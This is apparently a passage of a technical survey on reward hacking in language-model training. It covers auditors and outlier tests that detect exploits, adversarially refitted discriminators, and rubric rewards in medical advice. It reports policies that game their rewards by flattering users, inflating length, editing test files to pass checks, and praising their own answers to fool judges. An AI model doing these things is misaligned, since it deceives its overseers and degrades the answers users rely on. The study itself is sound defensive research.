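Learning to exploit one task can change behavior on another. After training only on code gaming, the Hacker was sycophantic in 58.7% of tests, compared with 36.2% for the SFT policy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These baselines match those of the older Llama-2-7B, not the model in the table above. Some of the rise may be a general effect of reinforcement learning, because the Hacker was not compared with a policy trained equally hard on something harmless.

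Detection transfers less well. Auditors transferred between sycophancy and length bias with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but between either of those and code gaming the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than guessing. An Auditor can therefore miss an exploit unlike the ones its Hacker found.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

InfoRM doesn't need examples of exploits. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model that squeezes each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. The training objective is

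$$\max\; I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the pair of responses, $S$ the compressed representation and $Y$ the annotator's choice. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping whatever predicts the choice, and the second charges it for keeping anything else.

This removes information that is irrelevant to the annotators' choices, but it can leave in spurious features that predict those choices. Length is one such feature, so the first term gives the model a reason to keep it. Policies trained with InfoRM still wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, so the compression apparently weakens the length bias. In a simulation with a larger reward model as the gold reference, the gold score kept rising with InfoRM but eventually fell with the standard model.

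Miao and colleagues also noticed that over-optimized responses lay far from the SFT policy's responses in the compressed space. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this into a statistical test. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response $s$ lies from the average SFT response $\mu$, relative to how much SFT responses vary in each direction:

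$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the SFT responses. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions, and SFT responses have a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A response 2 units from their mean in the first dimension has a distance of 2, and one 0.5 units from it in the second has a distance of 5. If the SFT responses follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them lie beyond 3.03, so the test flags the response at 5 and passes the one at 2.

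The share of flagged responses stays low early in training and then rises sharply. Stopping training at that point improved policies trained on a standard reward model more than a KL penalty did. Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward during training. With Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a KL penalty in 62.4% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and preferred the KL-penalty policy in 16.8%. On harmlessness prompts the margin was narrower, at 32.0% to 26.0%.

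The evidence that outliers are exploits depends on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, needlessly refused to answer or went off topic. These are crude failures, and a fluent answer that flatters the user would not count as hacked. The pattern also requires the compression, since outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. This may be why ARA needs a trained classifier to detect hacking in a standard model.

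### Good answers of an unfamiliar kind

The distance test flags responses that the SFT policy rarely writes, whatever their quality. The theory behind the penalty makes this plain. Miao and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the activations and that the preference data narrow the weights down to a region around the best estimate $\hat\theta$. The lowest reward that any weights in this region give to a response with activations $h$ is

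$$\hat\theta^\top h-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h},$$

where $B$ sets the size of the region. The quantity subtracted is the response's distance from the origin, and measuring from the average SFT response instead gives the penalty. The distance therefore shows how uncertain the reward is, and an excellent answer can have an uncertain reward.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 judged normal after reinforcement learning stayed close to the SFT responses, so ordinary improvement doesn't seem to trigger the test. But these were modest improvements to chat models, and the experiments did not include good answers chosen for being unlike anything the SFT policy writes.

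ARA has a similar weakness in its formula. If both responses in a preference pair are wrong and the preferred one is only more polite, the direction from rejected to preferred points towards politeness. If the Hacker writes a correct answer and the reward model rightly scores it higher, the answer will have a high $G$ and a low $C$, like the response at (0, 3) in the example, and will enter the training data as an exploit.

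Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on genuine responses that were poorly aligned with the preference direction and exploits that were well aligned with it. Its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, whereas the AUROC of an Auditor whose exploits were chosen by direction alone fell from 0.70 to 0.57. So the Auditor doesn't simply flag whatever departs from that direction. However, the genuine responses came from the preference data, so they were still familiar kinds of answers.

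The paper also reports that the Auditor misclassified between 4.4% and 8.6% of high-scoring responses, counting both false positives and false negatives. Error rates that low imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, but the paper reports 0.82 for sycophancy and 0.79 for length, so the error rates probably come from an easier set of responses.

Because training works on relative reward, wrongly flagging a good answer can steer the policy away from it, not just fail to reinforce it. Suppose a policy finds a new and better kind of answer that scores 1.0, and the Auditor, unsure about it, gives it a probability of 0.5. With $\gamma=2$, its reward is 0.25. A familiar answer that scores 0.9, with a probability of 0.89, gets 0.71, so training favors the familiar answer. Beigi and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ past its best value began to suppress genuine behavior. At the best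 value, helpfulness and coding held up, so the harm on these tasks was small.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show the benefit of favoring familiar responses most clearly. They worked with best-of-$n$ sampling and criticized an earlier safeguard for blocking better answers that were only slightly unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's activations on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, and they subtract its error from the reward.

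With 512 candidate answers per question, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, choosing by reward alone gave 1.7% accuracy, while choosing the most familiar answer regardless of reward gave 22.1%. Familiarity worked well here partly because every candidate came from the same unchanged policy. As a policy trains, it moves away from its starting point, and more of its good answers may look unusual.

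In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a word problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. They think the answer stood out because it ignored the required format, so the penalty would presumably have lowered a correct answer that ignored the format as well.

ARA and InfoRM both set their reference for a good answer before policy training starts. InfoRM takes it from the SFT policy, which training is meant to improve, and ARA takes it from preference data that may be no better. Discriminators trained on demonstrations use expert answers instead, which sets a higher standard but still penalizes good answers that the experts would not have written. In mathematics or code, where a program can check the result, a developer could measure this problem by collecting correct solutions that use methods absent from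 the reference data and counting how many the detector flags.

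## What happens when the reward is retrained against the current policy throughout?

ARA's Auditor stops learning when ordinary policy training begins, so a policy that later finds a new exploit can keep using it. A developer could instead continue retraining the reward on the policy's latest responses. The simplest way to do this needs no labelled exploits. A classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's current responses, and the reward for a response depends on the probability the discriminator assigns to it being a demonstration. If a feature appears more often in the policy's responses than in the demonstrations, the discriminator can use it to identify the policy's responses, so the feature loses its reward.

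### The scheme from imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed this scheme for control problems such as making a simulated humanoid walk. The learner had recordings of an expert but no reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. Collect behavior from the current policy.
2. Update the discriminator to separate that behavior from the expert's.
3. Update the policy to look more like the expert to the discriminator, with a limit on how far it can move at once.

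If $D(z)$ is the estimated probability that a response with features $z$ is a demonstration, the discriminator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log D(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1-D(z))],$$

and the best possible discriminator is

$$D^\star(z)=\frac{q_{\text{demo}}(z)}{q_{\text{demo}}(z)+q_{\text{policy}}(z)},$$

where $q_{\text{demo}}$ and $q_{\text{policy}}$ are the frequencies of $z$ in the two sets. When the frequencies match, $D^\star$ is one half everywhere and every response earns the same reward. On the harder control tasks the method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid it equalled the expert with every amount of data tested, while copying the expert's actions directly never got past 60%.

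### Three rounds with one feature

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only feature is whether an answer is longer than 600 tokens, and that 40% of the demonstrations are. The discriminator $D$ is a logistic regression, and the reward is $\log D$. The fitted weight on length is the log of the ratio between the odds of a long answer among the demonstrations and the odds among the policy's answers.

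| Round | Long answers from the policy | Weight on length | Reward for a long answer minus reward for a short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +1.79 | +0.69 |
| 2 | 70% | −1.25 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 45% | −0.20 | −0.10 |

In round 1 the policy writes fewer long answers than the demonstrations contain, so long answers earn more reward. Training then raises the share of long answers to 70%, which is too high, and refitting the reward makes the weight on length negative. By round 3 the policy is close to the demonstrations and length has little effect on the reward. If the developer had frozen the reward after round 1, long answers would still earn an extra 0.69, and training would keep pushing the policy to write more of them.

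The speed of the rise doesn't matter. A feature keeps its reward as it goes from 10% to 40%, even if that takes only a handful of steps, and starts losing reward once it passes 40%, even if it took a thousand steps to get there. Refitting compares the policy with an outside standard, so a rise alone doesn't reduce the reward, and how hard the feature is to produce doesn't affect the result.

### Eight named features

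Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, applied the scheme to a language model with a discriminator simple enough to interpret. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness grades from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five measure how much of the text belongs to each of five automatically extracted topics, and one is length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, each for either an adult or a child, and each audience has its own discriminator. Each refit gives half the weight to the original data and half to recent responses with matching demonstrations.

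Wiliński and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter SFT policy twice, once with the discriminator frozen after its first fit and once with it refitted throughout. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens.

| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, first 50 steps | 574 | 553 |
| Mean tokens, last 50 steps | 1,480 | 648 |
| AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

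The AUC, or AUROC, is how often the discriminator scores a demonstration above a policy response. An AUC of 0.076 means that the reward ranks a policy response above a demonstration about 92% of the time. A developer can compute the AUC without any quality labels, which makes it an easy way to check for possible exploitation. But it would also be low if the policy had become better than the demonstrations. In this run, the length figures and the poor win rate make exploitation the better explanation.

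Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could trace the failure to specific weights. The frozen discriminator had positive weights on length (+2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children) and on its square, although products with the other features complicate the total effect. These weights are odd because the SFT policy's answers were already slightly longer than the demonstrations. The answers and demonstrations were also nearly indistinguishable at the start, with an AUC of 0.522 in the refitted run. A discriminator fitted to such similar sets probably picks up accidental differences, which the squared term then extends to lengths outside the training data. In runs that started from the original model instead of the SFT policy, the frozen reward caused no comparable growth in length.

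Removing length from the feature list worked nearly as well as refitting the reward throughout. When Wiliński and colleagues removed it, the SFT policy reached 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with refitting, a difference well within the margin of error. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows which feature to remove, but this experiment can't show how well it works in that case, because length is the most familiar spurious feature.

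The refitted policy did not converge on the demonstrations either. During training, its overall distance from them in the eight features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while a language-model judge rated its answers higher. Wiliński and colleagues warn that an AUC near 0.5 doesn't establish that two distributions are the same. Their discriminator cannot separate distributions that match in the averages of the features, their squares and their products, even if they differ in other ways.

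### A discriminator that reads the whole response

Generative adversarial distillation does not use a feature list. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student model with an added scoring layer. It is in effect a reward model, trained with the usual paired loss, but the preferred answer always comes from the teacher and the rejected answer from the latest student, so the rejected examples stay current as the student changes.

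Chi and colleagues also tested a frozen reward. They trained a discriminator on the fine-tuned student's answers for two passes over the data, then used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. When the discriminator and student were trained together, answer length stayed stable for thousands of steps. PARED and this method have little in common beyond the comparison with a frozen reward, but the frozen reward failed in the same direction in both.

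Like ARA's Auditor, the discriminator must not become too strong relative to the student it trains against. Chi and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers while the discriminator trains on the same data. Without this warm-up for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain fine-tuning.

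### Joining a discriminator to a checker

Looking like a demonstration is not the same as being correct. VARL, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore multiplies the discriminator's probability by the verdict of a checker:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the checker}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

The function $\phi$ selects the part of the response that the discriminator receives. A wrong answer gets zero reward however human it looks, and a correct answer gets a higher reward if it resembles the demonstrations.

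On bug fixing, with human patches as demonstrations, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as the human ones. A policy trained on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but did so by rewriting programs from scratch despite an instruction not to. A policy trained on the discriminator alone kept its edits small but did not improve in accuracy. Damani and colleagues infer that a discriminator learns edit size much more easily than correctness, because demonstrations show edit size directly and correctness only implicitly.

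Their story-writing experiment revealed features that few developers would have listed. The "checker" was a language-model judge that compared each story with a human one. When a policy was trained on the judge alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories were much closer to the human ones in these features and won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%. The policy trained on the judge alone won slightly more often.

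When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's story length then swung up and down during training, as in the invented example but without settling. Training was steadier when they instead gave it short summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. Chi and colleagues did not report this problem with full responses, so it may depend on the task or on the warm-up.

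In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. Rewards for harmonic coherence had made the output less varied, and adding a discriminator's score to these rewards improved both variety and coherence.

#### A test with flawed demonstrations

Damani and colleagues tested cheating directly on Countdown-Code, where the policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The policy returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by editing the tests. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and one in ten of them passed this way.

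A policy that first imitated the demonstrations and then trained on the checker alone ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. VARL brought cheating down to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to about 60%. Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty is weak because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so the penalty on it is small, whereas the discriminator evaluates the answer as a whole.

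Cheating under VARL rose briefly around step 30 and then collapsed, as the formula for $D^\star$ predicts for a common exploit. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, a perfect discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1+0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.64.

By the same formula, if only 2% of the passing answers cheat, a cheating answer gets 0.83 and an honest one 0.48, so the reward favors cheating until it is as common as in the demonstrations. VARL ended with 1% cheating, compared with 10% in the demonstrations, which is better than the method guarantees. Perhaps the policy's cheating looked different from o4-mini's, or perhaps cheating was too rare after the collapse for training to revive it.

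On this task, the method worked less well when Damani and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them. With addition, an output detected as cheating still received the checker's point.

### Labels from correctness instead of origin

A discriminator labels every policy response as inferior. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also updates its reward model at every training step, but labels responses by whether they are correct. It works on math problems with known answers, and its reward model takes the reference answer as input along with the response.

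The positive examples are policy responses that Math-Verify, a rule-based program, accepts. In a test on 1,098 answers, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often fails to read answers in unexpected formats. Of the 738 answers it rejected, 204 were correct, so using rejected responses as negative examples would mislabel about 28% of them.

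Hong and colleagues therefore generate the negative examples. A language model rewrites an accepted answer so that it reaches a wrong result, and the rewrite counts as a negative only if Math-Verify rejects it. Math-Verify also rejects many correct answers, so its rejection is weak evidence that the rewrite is wrong. The label depends mostly on the language model having introduced an error.

With the reward model frozen, the training reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 and its accuracy collapsed. Hong and colleagues report that average accuracy fell from 54.93% to 38.91%, although the five benchmark scores they list for the collapsed policy average only 29%. With Cooper, which retrains the reward model throughout, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.02%. Training on Math-Verify alone, which is a fixed rule, reached 57.48%, so Cooper's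 advantage over it in mathematics is about half a percentage point. For developers who have to use a learned reward, the comparison with the frozen model is more useful.

It isn't obvious how Cooper prevents exploitation, since its negative examples are corrupted correct answers, not the policy's own exploits. The updates may change the reward model often enough that no single flaw raises the reward for long. Hong and colleagues point out that the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark held at about 89.7% throughout, but the frozen model started with nearly the same accuracy and was still exploited.

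Cooper's labels allow for improvement, because a correct solution from the policy can become a positive example even if it is unlike any in the training data, as long as Math-Verify can read the answer.

### When the policy is better than the demonstrations

All the discriminator methods assume that any difference from the demonstrations is a fault. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations include a check of the answer, that late in training 60% of the policy's responses do, and that these checks are correct and useful. The fitted weight on checking is then −1.25, the same as the weight on excess length in round 2 of the earlier example. The discriminator has only these frequencies, so it can't distinguish an improvement from an exploit.

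PARED's helpfulness feature has the same problem. If the policy's answers became more helpful than GPT-5.1's, refitting would tend to push the reward toward penalizing the extra helpfulness. The results don't show this, probably because a 3-billion-parameter policy was unlikely to become that helpful.

A student's measured score can exceed that of the teacher whose demonstrations it was trained on. With GPT-4o as the grader, Chi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 and its teacher scored 51.7. The student was also slightly ahead on three other test sets. But Chi and colleagues kept the best-scoring checkpoint of each run, which could explain margins this small, and their human evaluation did not include the teacher.

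A short feature list loosens the limit because the discriminator can't penalize improvements or exploits that the features don't capture. Ho and Ermon treated restricted features as a defect, since a learner can match or beat the expert on every listed feature and still behave quite differently. A developer who hopes to surpass the demonstrations might accept that risk. VARL also loosens the limit, because its checker keeps rewarding correct answers even when the policy succeeds more often than the demonstrators did. Among correct answers, though, familiar ones still get more reward, so a correct full rewrite would get less than a small edit even if it was clearer than any human patch.

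Discriminators learn some features that have nothing to do with quality. On held-out responses, PARED's discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers with an AUC of 0.875. When Wiliński and colleagues compared the demonstrations with GPT-5.1's own answers to the same requests without the audience instructions, the AUC was only 0.676. Much of the original separation apparently came from which model wrote the text. Choosing the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers with this reward beat a random choice in 58.2% of decided comparisons, a modest gain given the classifier's accuracy.

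### Is an adaptive reward still an imperfect one?

Beren Millidge suggested a related scheme in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025). A developer would remove essential information from a set of problems, so that a model could earn reward on them only by cheating, and train a detector to tell that model's output from honest solutions. The developer would then use the detector to catch cheating by the main model. Millidge listed several ways this could fail. Adversarial training is notoriously unstable, the main model might cheat in ways the first model never tried, and some tasks may have no honest solutions to learn from.

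In August 2026 Millidge raised a more basic objection to adaptive rewards in general. Retraining changes which behaviors are rewarded, but the policy still maximizes a reward that doesn't exactly match what the developer wants. The main difficulty is that the developer doesn't know which unforeseen behaviors are acceptable, and training the two models against each other doesn't provide that information. The policy can get scores for an unlimited number of responses, while the reward model learns about true quality only from a limited set of labelled examples. Without an outside standard, the two could end up with the same blind spot. Millidge expects such methods to help in the short term but fail under enough optimization pressure.

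The best reply is that demonstrations do give the discriminator an outside standard, and that its reward does not push the policy towards an extreme. A fixed reward for length keeps rising as answers get longer, but a refitted one stops favouring longer answers once the policy matches the demonstrations, so further optimization no longer pushes length up. The flat lengths in Chi and colleagues' run and the modest growth in PARED's are roughly what we would expect if this is right.

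The reply covers only what the discriminator can detect. PARED's helpfulness feature is a score from another language model, which a policy might learn to exploit. If flattering but empty answers raised the policy's average score to the demonstrations' level, its answers and the demonstrations would match on that feature. Refitting would then remove the reward for further flattery but would not push the policy to undo the flattery it had already learned.

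The reply also weakens as the policy catches up with its demonstrators. Once the two are equally good, matching the demonstrators is safe but no longer improves the policy. To go further, the developer needs labels that don't depend on the demonstrations, such as those Cooper gets from Math-Verify. In all of these language-model experiments, the policies had 14 billion parameters or fewer and began well behind their demonstrators, so the results don't show how a refitted reward would behave with a policy that has overtaken its demonstrators.

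Millidge's practical standard is less strict than the objection. Exploiting the reward only has to be harder for the policy than doing the task properly. VARL met that standard on Countdown-Code, where the honest solution was a short piece of arithmetic that the policy could learn. Tests with Wordle and other games suggested that the standard is more difficult to meet on harder tasks.

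## When is a feature that is cheap to produce genuine?

A unit after a number costs one extra word, and without it the number may be useless. A sentence praising the answer costs little more and tells the reader nothing. Production cost alone can't separate these two, and it fails in other ways as well:

| Kind of feature | Examples | What more of it does to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and genuine | Units, a needed warning, admitting uncertainty | Improves it, where the answer lacked the feature |
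| Cheap and spurious | Praise for the answer itself | Nothing, or lowers it |
| Costly and spurious | An elaborate but false derivation | Nothing, or lowers it |
| Genuine up to a point | Length, formatting | Improves it at first, then lowers it |

The table leaves out features that improve an answer but are hard to produce, such as a correct solution to a difficult problem, because nobody proposes to penalize them.

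### Cheap and genuine

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a judge checks one by one, and many of the criteria that matter are easy to meet. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained policies on rubrics for health and science questions. One question asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. A response earns 4 points for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement, which takes a single clause. In another, a user has a sore neck from looking at a phone, and a response loses 5 points for not advising them to see a professional if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. An untrained policy can probably write both sentences already but leaves them out, so a little training brings them in. A rule that penalized every feature that increases easily during training would remove them again.

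Admitting uncertainty is even cheaper. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and "I don't know" earned nothing. If the model would be right with probability $p$, answering earns $p-(1-p)\lambda$ on average. Admitting ignorance is therefore the better choice when

$$p<\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

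The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty near 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty near 9, it ended up saying "I don't know" to almost every problem, including most of those it used to solve. The phrase is equally easy to produce whether or not the model knows the answer, but it is genuine only on problems that the model would probably get wrong.

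Bottman and Oblomkov saw something similar when models judged whether programs were correct. They rewarded a model for calling a program buggy if it also gave an input that made the program fail. In one run, they trained only on buggy programs. After 10 steps the model recognized 92% of the buggy programs in a separate test, but by step 30 it called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80% before training. Tracking only the buggy programs would have shown a large improvement. A feature that is easy to produce should therefore be checked both on prompts that call for it and on prompts that don't.

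### Cheap and spurious

Self-praise earns reward only if the judge treats a response's description of itself as evidence. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues trained an SFT policy further against a rubric judge for science questions. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. The researchers then graded the flagged responses again with the same judge, telling it to give no credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its reward had depended on those claims.

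One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy's response claimed to contain the derivation, run to at least 7,000 words and meet the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. Another policy's response supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648. That policy had first learned to match the word probabilities of a stronger model that could see the rubric. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading barely changed its score. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the SFT policy learned to make such claims from demonstrations by a model that had been told to maximize the rubric score. If so, this is another case of a policy exploiting a judge's flaw because fine-tuning had made the exploiting behavior common enough to reward.

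Self-praise can also make a response worse. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares policies on 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The untrained policy ended 10 responses with a summary or self-assessment. Policies trained with one kind of rubric reward did so in 15 to 23 responses, and a policy trained with another kind did so in 133. In 56 of those, it explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. It also failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. The policy's accuracy rose by 12 points when the check also accepted responses that passed without their first line, last line or bold text, so much of the failure came from what the policy had added around the answer.

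Sometimes a feature that is easy to produce is spurious only because it is vague. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a judge accepts a generic statement instead of the specific information a criterion requires. Suppose a criterion requires a list of symptoms that should send a patient to hospital. Such a judge would give "Seek care if your symptoms worsen" the same reward as the list. GRPO would then reinforce both equally, and the generic sentence would spread because it is easier to write and fits almost any question.

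### Costly and spurious

The strict three-part format in the CHERRL experiments was the hardest planted feature to produce and was unrelated to the task, yet it spread on one of the two datasets. A test that flags only easy-to-produce features would have missed it.

False mathematical arguments can also take a lot of work. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for automatic grading of university-level proofs, cites earlier findings that leading models wrote confident, rigorous-looking proofs of false theorems. In its own tests, judges often gave partial credit to sound proofs of the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, gave a quarter of the marks to a coherent proof that didn't address the question. A policy could earn this credit without solving the problem, but it would still have to write a well-organized argument.

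Gupta and Joshi describe a related result for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Rewording the responses of a policy trained on one of these models removed 43% of the reward gain, so part of the reward had been for how the steps were phrased. A feature that is hard to produce is therefore not necessarily trustworthy. The difficulty is informative only when the feature is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one.

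### Genuine up to a point

Length has no single effect on quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer of $L$ hundred words has quality

$$q(L)=6L-L^2.$$

Suppose the first hundred words of an answer add 5 points of quality and each further hundred adds 2 points less than the one before. The fourth hundred then subtracts 1 point, and a 600-word answer is no better than an empty one. If the proxy gives the same positive reward for every hundred words, its reward has the right sign for the first 300 words and the wrong sign after that. Length therefore changes from a genuine feature to a spurious one as answers grow during training, and a developer who labels it only once will be wrong about either short or long answers.

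In Wang, Du and colleagues' runs, formatting was useful at first and mostly wasted later. Removing the reward for a feature altogether can also go too far, since an answer that is too short still gains from more explanation. A developer would do better to measure quality at several levels of the feature and find where adding more stops helping.

### When every criterion is reasonable

A policy can also do harm by collecting cheap features that are each worth having. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this in medical advice. The researchers used GRPO to train a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on questions that each came with its own rubric, typically of 20 to 30 criteria. A judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share that it met:

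$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. (Criteria with negative weights, which mark things to avoid, enter only the top sum.)

In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete signs of an emergency has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, has a weight of 8. Both criteria are reasonable, but meeting the second requires no medical judgment.

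A criterion's weight doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same reward, but the reminder is easier to produce, so the policy gains more from it per unit of effort.

The researchers measured the trained policy in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that a group of physicians agreed on. These were not used in training and concern whether the response makes the right decision for this user. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. Its agreement with physicians on these criteria was 0.62 on a standard measure, close to the average physician's 0.65.

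Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The responses became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that advice to seek emergency care shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from getting that care.

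In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. By contrast, almost all of the early gains in the runs of Wang, Du and colleagues were real. Whether a policy's early gains can be trusted seems to depend on the task and the reward, so a developer can't assume that the harm comes late in training.

### What the reward paid for

The researchers also tested the reward without training anything. They edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how much the reward changed, on a scale of 100:

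| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording the answer did, so the loss was within the noise. If the two effects are additive, an answer that omitted the advice and named one extra item would score about 6 points higher than the original.

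These edits help explain how criteria that are easy to satisfy can do harm without being spurious. A reminder to drink water may be worth including in an answer that already gets the urgent decision right. The harm comes when the reward for the reminder makes up for a missing decision, which a test of one feature at a time would not detect. Not every gain in this experiment came from a worthwhile addition, since naming an item without discussing it is closer to vacuous credit.

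### Making criteria hold together

If cheap criteria do harm by standing in for costly ones, a reward that doesn't allow the exchange should do less damage. The researchers therefore sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and paid for a group only if the response met all of its criteria. Let group $k$ have total weight $W_k$, and suppose the response meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Raising $p_i$ then increases the expected reward at the rate

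$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in k,\; j\neq i}p_j.$$

Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, two easy ones that the policy meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time. Under the original reward, a small increase in any of the three probabilities raises the expected reward at the same rate, a third of the group's weight. Under the grouped reward, the rate is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ of the group's weight for the hard criterion and $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ for an easy one, so it is 4.5 times as high for the hard criterion. Real criteria are not independent, but grouping should still shift the incentive toward the hard one.

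ProRubric, the method that the researchers propose, also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing. In the car accident example, the group about emergencies fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent. To find out what mattered, they compared ProRubric with several simpler changes:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
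|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge gives one score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness (8.9 of 28.1 points). The shorter limit cut answer length by 42% but made little difference. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria didn't help either, probably because meeting the easy criteria still earned reward. Fine-tuning on good responses from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data didn't cause the loss.

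Most of the loss remained, however. Even the ProRubric policy was 17 points below the untrained one on appropriateness, and its answers were still about three times as long. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by meeting another. Every reward also increased with extra material. Adding correct and relevant information that no criterion asked for raised the weighted-sum reward by 22.7 points in medicine, while the share of answers that a judge considered free of unnecessary material fell by 25 percentage points. So part of the harm came from replacing the important decision, and part came from increasing features beyond the point where more of them helped.

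### Where inflation went with improvement

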